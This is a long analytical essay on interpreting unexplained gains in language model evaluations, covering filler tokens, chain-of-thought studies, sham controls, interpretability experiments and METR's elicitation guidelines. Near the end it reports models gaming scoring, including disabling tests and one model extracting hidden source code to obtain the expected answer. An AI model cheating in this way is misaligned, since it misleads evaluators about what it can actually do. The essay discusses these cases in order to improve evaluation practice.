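In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported in an Alignment Forum post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*, that filler had begun to improve models' accuracy. He required Claude Opus 4.5 to answer mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. Adding filler before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem also helped.

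Repeated text, unlike filler, contains information about the problem. A model processes the opening of a problem before it reaches the question, and a second copy lets it process the opening again with the question in view. Pfau and colleagues built a puzzle with this difficulty by placing the key for decoding the numbers after the numbers. Their small model reached 94% when the numbers appeared again after the key. Repetition does not reliably help, though, as the tests of Re-Reading showed.

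Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested filler more broadly in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, using 13 models and 17 kinds of text, including counting, animal names, the digits of pi and the word "pause" repeated. Within each test, every problem had the same filler, as did the ten solved examples in the prompt. For most models, the researchers wrote "Answer:" themselves so that the model could not reason first. The table shows the effect of counting from 1 to 100 for seven of the models. The arithmetic problems have five to seven nested operations, and the multiplication problems have two four-digit numbers.

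| Model | Arithmetic without filler | Change with filler | Multiplication without filler | Change with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
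| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |

Each score comes from 1,000 problems. The published error margins, mostly around 1.5 points, are about one standard error, so changes of 3 points could be chance. The gains for Opus 4.5 are much too large to be explained by chance.

The largest gain that Baherwani and colleagues report is also the least reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but its interface did not let the researchers write "Answer:" for it. It reasoned in about 90% of its replies despite instructions not to, and the researchers discarded those. The problems that remained were probably the easy ones. Opus 4.5 showed the same bias. It scored 57.0% when the researchers prevented it from reasoning, but 67.4% when it was free to reason and they discarded the replies in which it did.

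Filler may give newer models more room to calculate, and a test of where the filler is placed supports this for Opus 4.5. On multiplication, repeating "pause" after the question raised accuracy from 71.8% to 80.7%, while repeating it before the question gave only 73.4%. This fits the explanation, because a model cannot work on a question using tokens that come before it.

An experiment on Qwen3-235B points to a different cause. With no solved examples in the prompt, counting as filler raised the model's multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.9%. Baherwani and colleagues then blocked the filler positions from using any earlier text, including the question, and the score was still 60.7%, even though the model could no longer use those positions to work on the problem. Perhaps the filler changed the position of the answer, or how the model spread its attention over the prompt. A gain from filler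 therefore does not show that a model has used the filler to calculate.

The content of the filler also matters, which suggests that the amount of calculation is not the only cause. With ten examples and 100 filler tokens, 12 of the 17 kinds of filler raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication score and five lowered it. In Qwen3.5-397B, a list of animals reduced the score from 90.6% to zero because the model wrote at length instead of using the short answer format. Fibonacci numbers as filler changed the score by only 1.5 points.

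Even where filler works, Baherwani and colleagues describe its benefit as small compared with that of ordinary reasoning on the same problems. Their results weaken the old claim that extra tokens alone do nothing, but most of the gain from chain of thought must still come from the other explanations.

### Content against length

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to separate the content of reasoning from its length. In one experiment, they had a model rewrite the correct solution to each GSM8K problem at several lengths, and removed the final step. They then gave this text to six models and asked for the answer.

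The shortest version averaged only 19 words, yet it raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over answering directly. Since so few words provide little extra computation, most of this gain must come from their content. This gain isn't quite the same as the one from chain of thought, however, because the models received correct intermediate results instead of having to produce them.

As a filler control, Wang and Reid padded the short solution with fluent but irrelevant text to about 119 words. The table compares this padded solution with the short one and with a fuller solution of about 139 words.

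| Model | Padded minus short | Fuller minus padded |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 points | +24.7 points |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

The fuller solution did better in every model, by more than chance would explain. Wang and Reid conclude that filler recovers none of the benefit of a longer solution, which is slightly too strong because filler produced a reliable gain in Mistral-7B. They also describe the padding as matched to their longest solutions, but those averaged 285 words, so the fair comparison is with the 139-word version. Baherwani and colleagues tested none of these six models, so the result does not conflict with the gains in Opus 4.5.

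Changing one correct step to an incorrect one lowered GSM8K scores by 5 to 20 points, which is further evidence that the models used the content of the steps. In another experiment, Wang and Reid replaced every number with a placeholder, and the advantage of long solutions over short ones grew to about three times its usual size. Without numbers, a short solution is little more than a row of placeholders, while a long one still describes which quantities to combine. The test is artificial, but it suggests that written steps preserve a plan as well as results.

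A model may respond differently to text supplied by someone else than to its own, so Wang and Reid also collected many replies from 25 models to the same questions. They paired short and long replies that followed the same plan, where the long reply was at least 1.5 times the length of the short one. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the long replies of most reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate than the short ones, with an interval from −1.0 to 0. For models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the long replies were 1.9 points more accurate. In those models, the long replies that did better more often contained checks of the work. Mere restatement made no difference in any group.

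Even the short replies in this comparison contained a full plan, so it shows only that adding words to adequate reasoning rarely helps. It cannot measure how much of the benefit of adequate reasoning comes from the computation that its tokens allow, because each useful step is itself made of tokens.

### Where the gain appears

If written steps help by carrying results from one calculation to the next, they should help most on problems with many dependent steps. Wei and colleagues found this pattern in early work. On word problems that take one operation, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without written steps. On MultiArith problems, which take several operations, written steps raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. Part of the contrast is a ceiling effect, since a model at 94.1% has little room to improve.

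*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain of thought gave large gains mainly on mathematics, logic and other symbolic problems, and much smaller gains elsewhere. On MMLU, direct answers were almost as accurate as those using chain of thought unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from carrying out symbolic steps more accurately, though passing those steps to a dedicated program worked better.

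This pattern is consistent with the computational theory but is not a strong test of it. We would expect the same pattern under the simpler idea that writing down a result saves the model from working it out again. The theory also accounted for the pattern only after the fact, since Wei and colleagues published their results before Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 proofs.

A sharper test would compare problems with the same number of steps, where the steps depend on one another in some problems and are independent in others. Filler should help mainly when the steps are independent. The evidence from Baherwani and colleagues is mixed. With filler, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick improved on multiplication, which involves many separate products of digits, but not on nested arithmetic, where some operations must wait for others. Opus 4.5 improved about equally on both. Its layers may be able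 to handle five to seven operations in sequence, and the nested arithmetic may have been too hard for the weaker models for filler to make a difference.

Knowledge seems to matter on some tasks outside mathematics. Chain of thought raised PaLM's score from 80.5% to 95.4% on questions about whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For example, if the sentence places a soccer player in an American football championship, the reasoning first names the sport of each. On CommonsenseQA, the same method lowered GPT-3's score from 79.5% to 73.5%. An evaluator could not have predicted which score would rise and which would fall from either the knowledge explanation or the theory of serial computation.

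### What remains open, and the problem of inert text

The evidence is strongest for the explanation that intermediate results help. Models from several families solve more mathematics problems when the text contains correct steps and fewer when a step is corrupted. The format explanation covers how a prompt gets a model to start writing steps, but not why the steps help. No one has measured what percentage of the gain comes from each cause, and separating the causes cleanly may be impossible because a written result provides both content and further computation.

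The role of training is much less clear. Chain of thought lowered the GSM8K scores of most of the small models that Wei and colleagues tested. The score of LaMDA with 8 billion parameters, for example, fell from 3.2% to 1.6%. These models had the same general design as the large ones, so in theory they get the same advantage from written steps. Wei and colleagues observed that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, but this doesn't explain what training a model needs to avoid that failure. It is equally unclear why filler helps Opus 4.5 but not GLM-5. Pfau and colleagues needed special training data to teach models to use dots, and nobody has shown where recent commercial models acquired the ability.

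This gap in the explanation affects the controls. In 2023, evaluators could reasonably treat filler as a sham prompt, because Wei and colleagues and Lanham and colleagues had both found it inert. Suppose an evaluator now tests a new technique on nested arithmetic, using counting from 1 to 100 as the sham, and the technique adds 12 points in both Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Based on the changes Baherwani and colleagues measured, its specific effect would be 0.8 points in Opus 4.5 and 13.3 in Qwen3-235B. An evaluator who checked the sham only on Qwen3-235B, found no gain from it and assumed the same of Opus 4.5 would overstate the technique's effect there by about 12 points.

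The spurious prompts showed that any added text might affect a model's results, so an evaluator should run each model on the same task with the sham and with no added text, and repeat this whenever the model changes. It also helps to read some of the replies. With Qwen3.5-397B, a list of animals used as the sham would have made almost any technique look very effective.

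## What does a mechanism tell an evaluator that a controlled test cannot?

Two cases from cardiology show why doctors still disagree about unexplained effects, a debate much older than language model evaluation. One treatment had a convincing mechanism but killed patients. Trials supported another treatment that the accepted mechanism gave reason to doubt.

Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. From the 1970s, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors had no verified evidence that this prevented sudden death. They reasoned that the extra beats would trigger a fatal rhythm if left untreated, so suppressing them would help patients live longer.

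The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs would prevent deaths. Its investigators accepted only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, and randomly gave them either a drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), as Journal Watch (1991) reported. The drugs did stop the extra beats, so the mistake was to assume that stopping them would remove the danger. Earlier records on the two drugs covered more than 3,000 patients and, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), contained no sign of the harm, probably because nobody could tell a death caused by the drug from one caused by the heart disease without a placebo group.

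Beta-blockers are the opposite case. They weaken the heart's contractions, so doctors long avoided them in heart failure, where the heart already pumps too weakly. Clinical trials then showed an unexpected benefit, which led to the drugs' widespread use, as *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* recounts. The usual explanation, that the drugs protect the heart from constant stimulation by adrenaline and related hormones, became generally accepted only afterwards.

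### Two kinds of evidence

Both cases seem to favor trials over mechanisms, but Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that causal claims in that field need both kinds of evidence. Williamson (2019) restates the thesis in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*. To establish that A causes B, one normally has to establish that the two are correlated when other likely causes are held fixed, and that some mechanism accounts for the correlation.

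Williamson argues that a correlation can have many sources besides causation. Researchers may have missed a common cause, measured the two groups differently, or looked at so many outcomes that one was bound to differ by chance. Evidence about mechanisms helps to exclude these other sources. In Williamson's example, two large studies found more of certain cancers among the heaviest mobile phone users, but the evidence for any mechanism was weak. The International Agency for Research on Cancer therefore judged chance or bias the most likely explanation, and considered the causal claim neither established nor ruled out.

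For Williamson, the thesis requires only evidence that a mechanism exists, and the details can remain unknown. He also lists clinical trials among the possible sources of that evidence. CAST is not a counterexample, because the doctors who prescribed the drugs had a proposed mechanism but lacked the correlation.

The philosopher Jeremy Howick objected in *Exposing the Vanities* (2011) that good controlled studies can establish causation without any reasoning from mechanisms. He added that such reasoning is more error-prone than its defenders assume, because the known mechanism is often only part of what the treatment does. The anti-arrhythmic drugs are a standard example. Howick did accept reasoning from mechanisms as evidence where it overcomes these problems. The ranking systems used in evidence-based medicine mostly place controlled studies above reasoning from mechanisms, and the Oxford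 Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine puts such reasoning at the lowest level.

Other philosophers have questioned how much the drug case shows. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* describes Holman's reply that the episode involved massive sponsorship bias by the drug industry, and so is not a sufficient reason to prefer statistical to mechanistic evidence in general. Illari (2011) takes a middle position in *Mechanistic evidence*, arguing that the thesis is ambiguous and that only two of its weaker versions deserve support.

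The weak version is almost too easy to satisfy for prompts. A language model is a computation, so if two prompts reliably lead to different answers, some chain of causes connects the wording to the difference. But that chain may not run through the ingredient and the ability named in the claim. For instance, the 12-point gain from a formatting instruction in the Wharton tests might have come through the scoring program instead. Reading a sample of the replies could settle this without access to the model's internals.

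### Where will the result hold?

The better argument for mechanisms is that they help an evaluator judge whether a result will transfer. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, argue that a trial alone doesn't show where else its result will hold. A trial estimates the average effect among its participants, which usually depends on what Deaton and Cartwright call support factors, the other conditions a treatment needs to work. The trial doesn't identify which support factors its participants had. Someone who wants to use the result elsewhere has to know what those factors are and check that they are present.

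Repeating a trial is not enough to show that its result will continue to hold. Deaton and Cartwright illustrate this with Bertrand Russell's chicken, which the farmer feeds every morning until the day he wrings its neck. The chicken had seen the same result hundreds of times, but it did not know why the farmer fed it, so it could not predict that he would stop.

CAST is an example of this problem. Its patients had survived a heart attack, and *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* notes that relatively few had undergone procedures to restore blood flow to the heart. Researchers later attributed the extra deaths to scar tissue and parts of the heart that still lacked blood. Guidelines nonetheless extended the ban on flecainide to all structural heart disease, including thickened hearts. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* calls this a major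 error of interpretation, because no direct data supported it. If the later explanation is right, a patient without scarring or poor blood flow may face much less risk. The placebo comparison could not have shown this, although doctors who lacked the explanation had good reason to be cautious.

CAST needed 1,498 patients, and some died as a result, whereas an evaluator can retest a prompt on each new model in an afternoon. An evaluator who can always test a gain on the model and task in question before relying on it has little need for a theory about transfer. This argument seems decisive for a prompt that helps a company sort its invoices.

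Relying on retesting is less convincing when evaluators cannot sample the cases that matter. For example, a policy may have to cover models that do not exist yet. Retesting will eventually show whether a gain carried over to those models, but too late to inform decisions made before they existed.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a model fails with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. Five hundred clean runs therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%. To rule out a rate of one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million clean runs, all under the conditions in which people will use the model.

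Adversarial prompts are even harder to sample, because an attacker looks for the prompt most likely to make the model fail. The irrelevant prompts about sealed chambers and silent rites came from a search through fewer than a hundred candidates, and a determined attacker can try far more. A high average score on ordinary prompts is weak evidence about what such a search would find.

A mechanism can sometimes cover every case that testing did not sample. If the conjecture behind it is true, the theoretical limit on a model's ability to follow long series of swaps without written steps applies to every prompt, including ones an adversary has yet to write. No finite set of tests could establish that. Most findings about the insides of language models are much narrower, because they concern particular parts of one trained model and, like prompts, need retesting on the next model.

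### Patching, ablation and steering

To establish a mechanism inside a model, researchers have to change something inside it and observe the output. In a transformer, each token has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. These numbers can be treated as coordinates in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a particular pattern in them is called a direction.

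In activation patching, the researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer moves toward the first. In ablation, the researcher removes a component or direction to see whether the behavior depends on it. In steering, the researcher adds a direction to see whether it is enough to produce the behavior. All three disturb the model, which may change its answers for reasons unrelated to the supposed mechanism. Each experiment therefore needs a sham control, a disturbance of the same size that leaves that mechanism alone.

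Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, ran an ablation with several such controls on Minerva-7B, an Italian–English model, using falsehoods about 25 facts. Four styles of prompt stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, and the model was wrong only 11 times out of 100. When the prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the model accepted the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts. An evaluator who had tried only the first four styles would have badly underestimated the problem. A more varied behavioral test exposed it without any knowledge of the model's internals.

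Davide and Collovà ran the internal experiment to find out why the falsehoods persisted. They used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into vocabulary. In 25 of the 29 wrong answers, the true name was still among the ten highest-ranked words in the model's middle-to-late layers. They then removed the direction for the false name from layers 19 to 29 and had the model answer again. They also tried removing other directions.

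| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Answers changed in any way |
|---|---|---|
| False name | 11 of 25 | 22 |
| Random direction | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| True name | 0 | 12 |

Two people judged the answers in the first two rows without knowing which direction was missing. They agreed on whether the model had corrected itself in 84% of the false-name answers. An automatic search for the true name would have been less reliable, because it counted as corrected some answers that were still false and one kind of answer that had become worse. The zeros in the last two rows come from this search, but blind judging would probably not have changed them, because the search tends to overcount corrections.

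All 11 differences between the false name and the random direction favored the false name. If each difference were equally likely to favor either one, all 11 would favor the same one only about once in 1,000 attempts. The intervention also made three answers worse.

The controls are weaker than the significance test suggests. Davide and Collovà say that removing the true name is about as disruptive as removing the false one, but removing the true name changed 12 answers and removing the false one changed 22. Removing a random direction disturbs the model even less. Minerva's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction holds on average only 1/4,096 of the activity (measured by squared length), while the direction for a name that the prompt has just mentioned probably holds much more. Removing the direction for another name in the same prompt would be a better control.

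A simpler explanation, which none of the four rows excludes, is that the method may work mostly by stopping the model from producing a word. A model that can't write the false name may write the true one simply because it is the next most likely. Davide and Collovà's own check suggests this. They removed the true name's direction on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, and the name disappeared from 99 answers. In one of them, the model gave the painter of the Mona Lisa as "an Italian artist named Italian painter". The check also confirms that the method removes what it should. An evaluator could test the simpler explanation by forbidding the false name in the output without changing the model's internal activity. If that corrected as many answers, the internal experiment would have explained little.

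Davide and Collovà also trained a probe on the model's internal activity to tell true premises from false ones. It was right 77% of the time at layer 10, yet removing its direction corrected none of the 25 answers. They conclude that a concept can be readable inside a model without influencing what the model writes. This is an important warning about explanations that rest on probes alone, but their experiment is less clear support for it. They removed the direction only from layers 19 to 29, where the probe was right just 61% of the time, and did not show what happens when it is removed from the layer where it was most readable.

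### A sham prompt for a claim about features

People often explain a prompting gain by saying that the instruction activates a particular feature in the model. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used a sham prompt to test such a claim in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, a study of whether models see connections that the evidence does not support. In one scenario, an employee loses a promotion the day after noticing a burst of emails between the boss and a coworker. The model rates how likely the coworker is to be connected to the decision on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means "uncertain". Across this scenario and a similar one, people's ratings averaged 4.34 and Llama-8B's averaged 5.94.

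Llama's rating fell to 4.90 when the prompt included a reminder to consider alternative explanations, weigh the evidence and acknowledge uncertainty. To find out why, Mai and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. In all three models they examined, the reminder made features they had labeled as analytical more active and features tied to the details of the story less active.

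Any added text might have had this effect, so they also tested a placeholder reminder of about the same length, which asked the model to read the scenario carefully, follow the rating scale and justify its answer. The placeholder produced smaller or inconsistent changes, and only the real reminder substantially raised the analytical features. Length and a general instruction to be careful are therefore unlikely to explain the increase.

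The placeholder also cannot rule out that the analytical features respond only to the reminder's wording. The real reminder contains phrases such as "alternative explanations" and "weigh evidence", which the placeholder lacks, and features that respond to those topics would become active when the model merely reads the words. A stricter sham would keep the vocabulary but drop the instruction, perhaps by saying that another assistant had once weighed the evidence and outlined alternative explanations for a different case. If the analytical features became just as active but the ratings stayed high, the features would reflect the prompt's wording and play no role in the improvement.

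Steering tests the causal claim more directly. Mai and colleagues took the ten features that the reminder had changed most and added those changes to the model's activity while it answered without the reminder. They did this for the ratings and for a second task, in which the model reads about two groups of animals and picks a teammate from one. Both groups have the same ratio of good to bad deeds, but one has twice as many descriptions. An unbiased model would choose the smaller group about half the time. The table shows the results for Llama-8B.

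| Signal added during the answer | Chose the smaller group | Connection rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 5.94 |
| Ten most-changed features | 35% | 4.48 |
| Ten random features | 29% | 5.31 |
| Random vector of equal size | 15% | 5.88 |
| Most-changed features, reversed | 19% | 5.98 |

The choice of sham matters as much here as it did for prompts. Against the random vector, the ten chosen features have a specific effect of 20 points on the choice of group. Against ten random features, it is 6 points, which chance could easily explain with 100 answers per condition, so this result gives no good reason to single out the chosen features as the explanation for the group choices. On the connection ratings, the chosen features beat the random ones by 0.83, which is probably too much for chance. Random features are the stricter sham because Mai and colleagues changed each one as the reminder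 does, so those changes may include part of whatever makes the reminder work.

The last row also fits the explanation poorly. If these features reduce the bias, the reversed signal should increase it. Both scores had room to get worse but barely changed, although the reversed signal raised the number of unusable answers to 37. The mechanism is therefore a reasonable hypothesis for the ratings and a weak one for the choice of group. The mechanism also varies between models. On a similar task about two companies, the reminder shifted the balance between positive and negative features one way in a DeepSeek model and the opposite way in Gemma.

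### Few-shot prompting, partly explained

Researchers have been trying to connect controlled tests with internal mechanisms for longer in few-shot prompting than in any other kind of prompting. The user puts a few solved examples in the prompt, such as three film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", then asks the model to mark a new one. This usually raises scores, and the obvious explanation is that the model learns from the examples how labels relate to reviews.

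Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by giving the examples random labels, so that a glowing review might be labelled "negative". As in a sham prompt, the random labels keep the form of the examples but remove the information that was supposed to help. Accuracy usually fell by no more than about five points. Replacing the labels with random English words, or the reviews with unrelated sentences, tended to lower accuracy more. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the model what kind of text to expect and which answers were allowed, while the model used what it already knew to match texts to answers.

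This was a good explanation of the models that Min and colleagues tested, but it did not fully apply to larger ones. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) reversed every label in the examples, so that good reviews were consistently labelled "negative". Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers. The largest models followed the reversed labels, and so scored well below chance against the true ones. The larger models could evidently learn a rule from the examples, even one that contradicted their training. Random labels are a poor test of this ability because they contain no rule to learn.

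Behavioral tests had found that examples can help a model recognize a familiar task or learn a new rule, but they could not show what inside the model carries the task or rule from the examples to the answer. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) investigated this with activation patching. The researchers gave a model pairs such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", followed by a new word whose opposite it had to supply. They then shuffled the second words so that the pairs no longer showed a consistent task, and copied activity from the intact runs into the shuffled ones, one attention head at a time. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. For a few heads, copying the activity restored much of the model's confidence in the right answer.

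Todd and colleagues added up the average outputs of these heads to get one list of numbers for each task, which they called a function vector. When they added the vector for opposites to the model's activity on a prompt with no examples, the model tended to give the opposite of the word in the prompt. Across several such tasks, adding the vector raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, from under a tenth to more than half.

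Comparing prompts could not have shown this. A sham prompt can show that an ingredient matters, but the function vector reproduces much of the benefit without the ingredient, which is strong evidence that the researchers found part of how the ingredient works. Such evidence is missing for "Take a deep breath" and for the bans on filler words. However, the function vector tasks had very short answers, such as opposites and capital cities, and the vector recovered only part of the benefit of real examples.

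An older theory attributed learning from examples mostly to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ablated induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models. Removing the function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more, especially in the larger models. Much of the damage from removing induction heads came from heads that belonged to both groups. The older theory had looked convincing partly because researchers had not compared induction heads with function-vector heads.

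Even with a better account of the attention heads, an evaluator would not know whether to put examples in a prompt. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that few-shot prompting consistently made its reasoning model R1 worse, and advised users to state the problem directly. Research on function vectors did not predict this. The easiest way to discover it was to run R1 with and without examples.

### Behavior first or explanation first

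In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan use this history to argue for treating prompting as a science in its own right. They compare language models to a newly discovered organism and prompting to the study of its behavior. Few-shot learning and chain of thought both came from people trying prompts, while Holtzman and Tan think research on internal mechanisms has so far largely confirmed existing hypotheses. They point out that plant breeders had systematic methods for producing the crops they wanted long before anyone understood genes.

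Behavioral studies can also explain a model's abilities. GPT-4 can decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. *Embers of Autoregression*, a study that used only prompts, found that models do well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and much worse with other shifts. This pattern points to a cause in the training data and lets an evaluator predict where the ability will fail, which is what Deaton and Cartwright want from a mechanism.

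Holtzman and Tan are less persuasive about the danger of trying many prompts and reporting the best. They reply that a model always needs some prompt, so a better result from a better prompt is a real capability of the model and prompt together. That is true only if the gain holds on a held-out set. They also expect that testing a technique across models will separate fundamental abilities from the quirks of one model, but this works only for models that already exist.

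They want prompting to complement research on mechanisms. They suggest a cycle in which researchers find odd behavior through prompting, look for its cause with internal experiments, and use what they learn to choose new prompts. They concede that internal methods are better for reconstructing an exact algorithm, as researchers have done for small models that add numbers on a clock face. They think this would take too many resources for frontier models, and they cite evidence that sparse autoencoders are unreliable. That criticism also applies to the feature analysis by Mai and colleagues.

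Holtzman and Tan cite Lipton and Steinhardt's 2018 complaint that papers fail to identify the sources of their gains in support of their own position, as evidence that the field values new algorithms too highly. The complaint is mostly about missing comparisons, which an evaluator can run on a prompt without any theory of the model's internals. Lipton and Steinhardt also object to papers that present speculation as explanation. One of their examples is batch normalization, a training method whose inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift". The method remained useful after later experiments cast doubt on that account.

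On this reading, someone who reports that banning filler words adds six points, and who has tested the gain with a sham control and a held-out set, has answered most of the complaint. If they add that the ban works by disrupting shallow habits of phrasing, they are making a further claim. An intervention inside the model that produced the gain without the ban would be good evidence for that claim.

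## How should an unexplained rise in measured capability be treated?

If a model solves a problem by legitimate means, it can solve that problem, whatever prompt it was given. This would be true even if a sham prompt had worked just as well. An evaluator can therefore accept an unexplained gain as evidence that the model can do at least that much.

In symbols, let s(e) be the model's true success rate on a set of tasks with elicitation method e, and let C be the highest rate that any method within a given budget would reach. Then, for every method,

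s(e) ≤ C

PaLM 2-L scored 80.2% on GSM8K with the "deep breath" phrase, so its C was at least about 78%, allowing for chance on 1,319 problems. Its 34.0% score with no phrase was also a lower bound, but a much less useful one.

The inequality supports only "at least" claims. To credit the breath instruction for the gain, evaluators would still have to compare it with a sham prompt. The inequality also can't be used to rank models. Suppose model A scores 70% after a month of prompt tuning and model B scores 60% with a plain prompt. B might reach 80% with the same tuning. Trends over time are hard to interpret for a similar reason, because if evaluators get better at elicitation every year, scores will rise even if the models stay the same.

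A lower bound also can't show that no better prompt exists. This matters most for safety, because a company that claims its model can't help anyone build a weapon is making a claim about C. Failed attempts support that claim only if there is reason to think other people's attempts would fail too.

### Checks that even a lower bound needs

The argument depends on the words "by legitimate means", so an evaluator has to rule out at least four other ways of getting a high score.

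| Other source of the score | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | The model finds the solution in a file or online | Read the transcripts, block the source and rerun |
| Training on the test | The model memorized the benchmark | Show it only part of each question, or use newly written ones |
| Scoring exploits | The model disables a test that its code should pass | Read the successful runs and rescore them with tests the model can't reach |
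| Selection among attempts | The evaluator reports the best of many runs | Count every attempt and repeat the best method on new questions |

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorization by showing models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, completed the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none of the questions word for word and answered 2% correctly. A high MATH-500 score for this Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that it can solve unfamiliar problems.

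The effect of selecting the best of several tries depends on who can recognize a right answer. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random will be right at least once in ten tries 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). If the evaluator uses the answer key to pick the right try, the evaluator, not the model, has supplied the right answer. But someone who wants to break into a computer can try 100 programs written by the model and see which one works. For that threat, success within 100 attempts is a fair measure of what the model makes possible.

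### Sorting failures by cause

To establish what a model can't do, evaluators have to interpret its failures, and official practice calls for some explanation of them. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks, published elicitation guidelines for estimating what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work. The evaluator improves the agent on practice tasks, runs it on test tasks, and sorts the remaining failures by cause.

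| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and rerun, patch the run by hand, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it, after trying to fix such failures on the practice tasks |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the practice tasks and leave what remains |

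METR gives criteria for deciding when a model's bad habit is spurious. An attentive person with no special expertise should be able to notice and correct the mistake. The mistake should also appear repeatedly and mostly in the same direction, as when a model always assumes a task is easier than it is.

This sorting requires only modest explanation from the evaluator, who has to write down why each imperfect run fell short but can usually find the reason in the transcript, without looking inside the model. The requirement applies mainly to failures. If fixing a bug raises the score, METR does not ask which part of the fix was responsible.

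METR is more cautious about explaining away successes, because a developer that wants its model to look safe has a motive to call them flukes. It advises evaluators to exclude a task as memorized only if they have specific evidence beyond a surprisingly high score, such as the model quoting long passages from a published solution, or writing a working program in one go when the task normally takes debugging. It also advises them to alter and rerun a task only after they find a clear bug, or after new human trials show that the task has become much easier.

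METR's option of counting a refusal as a success weakens the lower bound, because it assumes the model can do the task. The resulting score is an estimate that could be too high. Fixing the refusal and rerunning the task shows the evaluator whether the model can do it.

The guidelines don't produce a strict upper bound either. Evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, but METR accepts that another team might find a way by trying 100 strategies for a week. METR describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". When it published them, it had not completed an evaluation using this method or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as expected.

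### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Scoring exploits complicated the attempt. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

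| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

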